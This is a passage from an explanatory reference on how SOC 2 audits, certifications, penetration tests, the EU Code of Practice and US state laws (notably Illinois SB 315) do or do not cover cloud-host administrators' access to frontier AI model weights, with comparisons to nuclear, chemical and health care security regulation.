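Under a carve-out, the developer must still describe which services the provider performs and what types of controls it expects the provider to have, as the accounting firm Schneider Downs explains in *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*. But nobody tests those controls for the developer's report. A large cloud company probably wouldn't want each customer's auditor to inspect its hosts, so the carve-out is often the practical choice.

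Take a hypothetical developer that runs its model on rented servers. Its report covers July 2025 to June 2026 and describes its login system, permission checks and rules for releasing keys. It carves out the data center, the hosts and the hypervisor, and states that the developer expects the provider to restrict administrator access to them. A customer who wants to know who can reach the hypervisor has to get the provider's report and join the two:

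1. She checks that the provider's report covers the same service. It might include ordinary virtual machines but omit a new accelerator cluster.
2. She compares the dates. If the provider's audit year ended in March, no auditor has examined its controls for April to June. The provider may send a letter stating that nothing important changed, but that is its own claim.
3. She looks for the control that the developer expects. Schellman, another audit firm, advises checking whether the provider's auditor gave an unqualified opinion, meaning one without reservations, and whether any exceptions affect the service.
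4. She reads what the provider expects its customers to do, which might include switching on confidential computing or holding their own keys. Then she returns to the developer's report to see whether it does these things.
5. She looks for another carve-out. If the provider rents space from a colocation firm, the technicians who can open the racks may appear only in a third report.

At best, someone reading the provider's audit report learns that hypervisor access requires approval and that the auditor found no exceptions in a sample. The reader may still not know how many people have this access, whether they can read a running model's memory, or whether one of them could also get a key released. The provider's auditor had no particular reason to know that these hosts held a frontier model, the developer's auditor did not look below the virtual machine, and nobody tested the two companies'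 controls together.

A different AICPA examination would suit this problem better because it covers an organization's whole program for managing cybersecurity risk. Management remains responsible for every control, whoever operates it, so the auditor can't leave out the hypervisor just because it belongs to a cloud provider.

Real arrangements can be harder to follow than this example. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026) lists Microsoft as processing customer data for OpenAI's API and business versions of ChatGPT in many countries. A customer would have to read OpenAI's SOC 2 report to learn how the auditor treated Microsoft's controls, and OpenAI gives that report only to authenticated users of its portal.

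### Certificates for customer products

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) has a table showing which products each audit covers. In the July 2026 version, most of the eight business products are in scope for SOC 2 Type II, ISO/IEC 27001 and a related privacy standard, and the others are in scope for two of the three. Two government products have FedRAMP authorization at the low and moderate levels. The table lists only products that customers use, and has no row for a research cluster or for the storage that holds model weights.

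Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type I and II, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 (a standard for managing AI systems) for commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API. Carahsoft, which sells software to governments, says in *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude* that these products run in Anthropic's "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment". "Production environment" seems to mean the servers that answer customers, and it is unclear from this description whether the auditor also examined the clusters where Anthropic trains and tests new models.

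The servers that run a customer product load the model's weights, so an audit of the product may cover some controls that also protect those weights. But customers who read SOC 2 reports mostly want to know whether their own data is safe. According to Carahsoft, Anthropic separates each organization's data from every other's. This separation can work perfectly without limiting who can read the weights, because the same weights serve every customer.

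Audits are less likely to cover the systems that run an unreleased model, because no customer product uses it yet. A small group seeking exclusive access would want such a model most. An auditor could find no problems with ChatGPT Enterprise while an engineer secretly ran an unreleased model on a research cluster.

OpenAI and Anthropic may have commissioned private examinations of their research systems. Some audited systems, such as the one that handles employees' logins, may serve both research and products. The public lists don't show whether either is true, but a customer could ask for the system description in the SOC 2 report and search it for the word "weights".

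Some security credentials involve no auditor. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) is a Level 1 listing, which a company gets by filling in a yes-or-no questionnaire about its own controls.

### Testing what an administrator could take

An auditor checks whether a company does what it says it does. A penetration tester tries to break in, and a red team makes a broader attempt while imitating a particular kind of attacker. For the layers beneath the application, the most informative exercise would start by giving the tester an ordinary host administrator's account.

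The developer could place a file of random numbers, as large as a real model, on a host and protect it exactly like the weights. A tester would try to copy it out, and the developer would record whether that worked, how long it took and when somebody noticed. In a physical version of the test, the tester could start with a repair technician's badge and a work order for the neighboring rack. The tester could also try to start an unapproved job, which would show whether anyone compares running jobs with the approved ones.

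This test would answer the question that the two SOC 2 reports left open, because the tester would face both companies' controls at once. It would need the provider's agreement, since a customer can't normally authorize an attack on the provider's hypervisor. A successful attack would show the developer that a route exists, but routes may remain even if the tester fails, perhaps ones that the rules of the exercise excluded.

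Published results from two tests described earlier cover only parts of this problem. Hacktron AI's researchers broke into OpenAI's systems from outside, and NVIDIA's team tested BMC firmware, not a developer's data center. We can't tell from either result how far a legitimate administrator of a frontier cluster could get.

OpenAI pays outside researchers who report vulnerabilities. This helps find software flaws, but most outsiders don't have a login to the management network. An administrator's ordinary ability to read a server's memory isn't a bug, so reporting it wouldn't earn a reward.

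Auditors also lack detailed standards for some of the most relevant protections. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures in RAND's SL2 to SL4 with five widely used sets of standards and guidance. They found no explicit standard for several measures, including simulated attacks in which a team tries to steal the weights, monitoring of interactions with the weights, and four independent layers of security. They also thought confidential computing needed its own technical standards, which Anthropic had asked the US government in March 2025 to develop. The more recent RAND and NIST documents may fill some of these gaps, but an auditor could check every item on the older lists and still miss these protections.

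### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission released a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and companies that sign the Code agree to a particular way of doing so.

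The Code covers more of the lower layers than the product certificates do. According to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, signatories need "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for their models and physical infrastructure throughout a model's life. The aim is to prevent unauthorized access as well as theft, so the requirement should also cover someone who secretly runs a model without copying it. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists security measures that include protecting unreleased model parameters (the weights) and guarding against insider threats.

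ALLAI adds that the appropriate measures depend on a specified "Security Goal". If that goal covers insiders only in general terms, a regulator may struggle to tell whether it includes a cloud provider's host administrators or a contractor who repairs servers.

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories accept that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art" in their measures, unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with something less advanced. This general principle may matter more over time, because as confidential computing gets faster and supports larger models, a signatory will find it harder to justify leaving it out.

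### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, require large developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026 with substantially the same core requirements, including cybersecurity protections for model weights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The main difference is that Illinois requires an annual independent audit, while California and New York do not, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

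The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, covers insiders. From 2028, it requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer secures unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". A large developer is one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million.

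The Illinois bill's wording covers a cloud provider's administrator whether or not she counts as an insider, a question Anthropic's ASL-3 leaves open. The bill doesn't define "unreleased", but the word probably refers to the weights and not the product, so a public chatbot whose weights remain secret would also be covered. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same duty to secure unreleased weights in the enacted law.

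The bill requires a developer to describe its practices, publish them and follow them, but it sets no minimum standard for them. A developer could comply in full by publishing and following a framework that requires background checks and a two-person rule for researchers but doesn't mention hypervisors.

The bill also treats the three harms from the start of this reference quite differently:

| A host administrator | Must the framework address it? | Must the developer report it within 72 hours? |
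|---|---|---|
| Copies unreleased weights | Yes, as an unauthorized transfer | Only if death, injury or catastrophic harm follows |
| Secretly runs the model in place | Only as part of managing catastrophic risk from internal use | Only if death, injury or catastrophic harm follows |
| Deletes query logs | Not specifically | Not for the deletion alone |

Under the bill's definition of a critical safety incident, a developer would therefore not have to report that a copy of its best model had been stolen if it found no resulting harm. Many insider cases would still go unreported. A developer must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, but these would omit any job that someone had hidden from the developer.

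### What the Illinois auditor can examine

The auditor's main task is to decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The auditor also has to assess the developer's internal controls in detail. A rule in the framework that nobody can read weights from a host without a second person's approval gives the auditor something much more definite to test than a commitment to "appropriate access controls".

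The auditor gets all "materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The bill doesn't specifically mention entering a data center or testing a live server. An auditor could argue that these are necessary, but a developer might reply that "materials" means documents. The developer can restrict copying and note-taking to protect its secrets. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety, which is a different field from firmware verification or hypervisor configuration.

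The developer can't make the auditor's pay depend on the result, and neither can have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer can remove details that would endanger its cybersecurity, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as that is safe.

A developer also can't make materially false or misleading statements about following its framework. Specific promises therefore carry legal weight, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to replace them with vague ones.

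### Lessons from nuclear, chemical and health care rules

Mitch and colleagues studied US security rules in several industries to see what makes companies follow them. They concluded that effective systems need a capable overseer, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. When one of these is weak, companies comply less consistently.

The evidence for independent checks is strong. The US health department at first relied mainly on health care organizations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread noncompliance, including organizations without basic safeguards for electronic records. The Defense Department let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some lacked ordinary protections such as multifactor authentication. An AI developer's statement about its host administrators deserves at least as much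 checking, because those administrators' access is harder to see.

Audits can also fail. In 2024, the health department's inspector general found that the department's audits were too narrow to assess how well organizations protected electronic records. In the payment card industry, some approved scanners missed known vulnerabilities, and companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. An Illinois auditor who reads the framework but doesn't check anything beneath the virtual machine could repeat both mistakes.

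Chemical plants also had to write their own security plans, and the government reviewed whether those plans met 18 performance standards. Illinois has developers write their own plans but sets no comparable list of security outcomes. A regulator could add an outcome for the lower layers, such as that no single administrator at the developer or its cloud provider can copy or run an unreleased model unnoticed. Developers could meet it with confidential computing, two-person sessions or some other method, and an auditor could test the result.

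The chemical rules also show how such a system can become outdated or lapse. An independent review found that the government hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for these plants in more than a decade. The government's legal authority to enforce the rules expired in 2023. A standard written for today's accelerators would probably be out of date much sooner.

Nuclear regulation is even stricter. Operators must report events that could compromise security, inspectors concentrate on plants with repeated or serious problems, and the regulator can revoke a license. Mitch and colleagues' strictest proposal for AI similarly includes in-person inspections, government penetration tests and protection for whistleblowers. This proposal would cost developers the most and might slow them down.

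The small number of frontier developers makes such inspections more practical than in health care, where a staff that once shrank to 60 investigators oversaw more than a million organizations. But Mitch and colleagues couldn't determine which system produces the best security, because too little data on companies' security is public. Inspectors of AI developers would also need access to the cloud providers' hosts and buildings. Otherwise, like the SOC 2 auditor, they couldn't check anything beneath the virtual machine.
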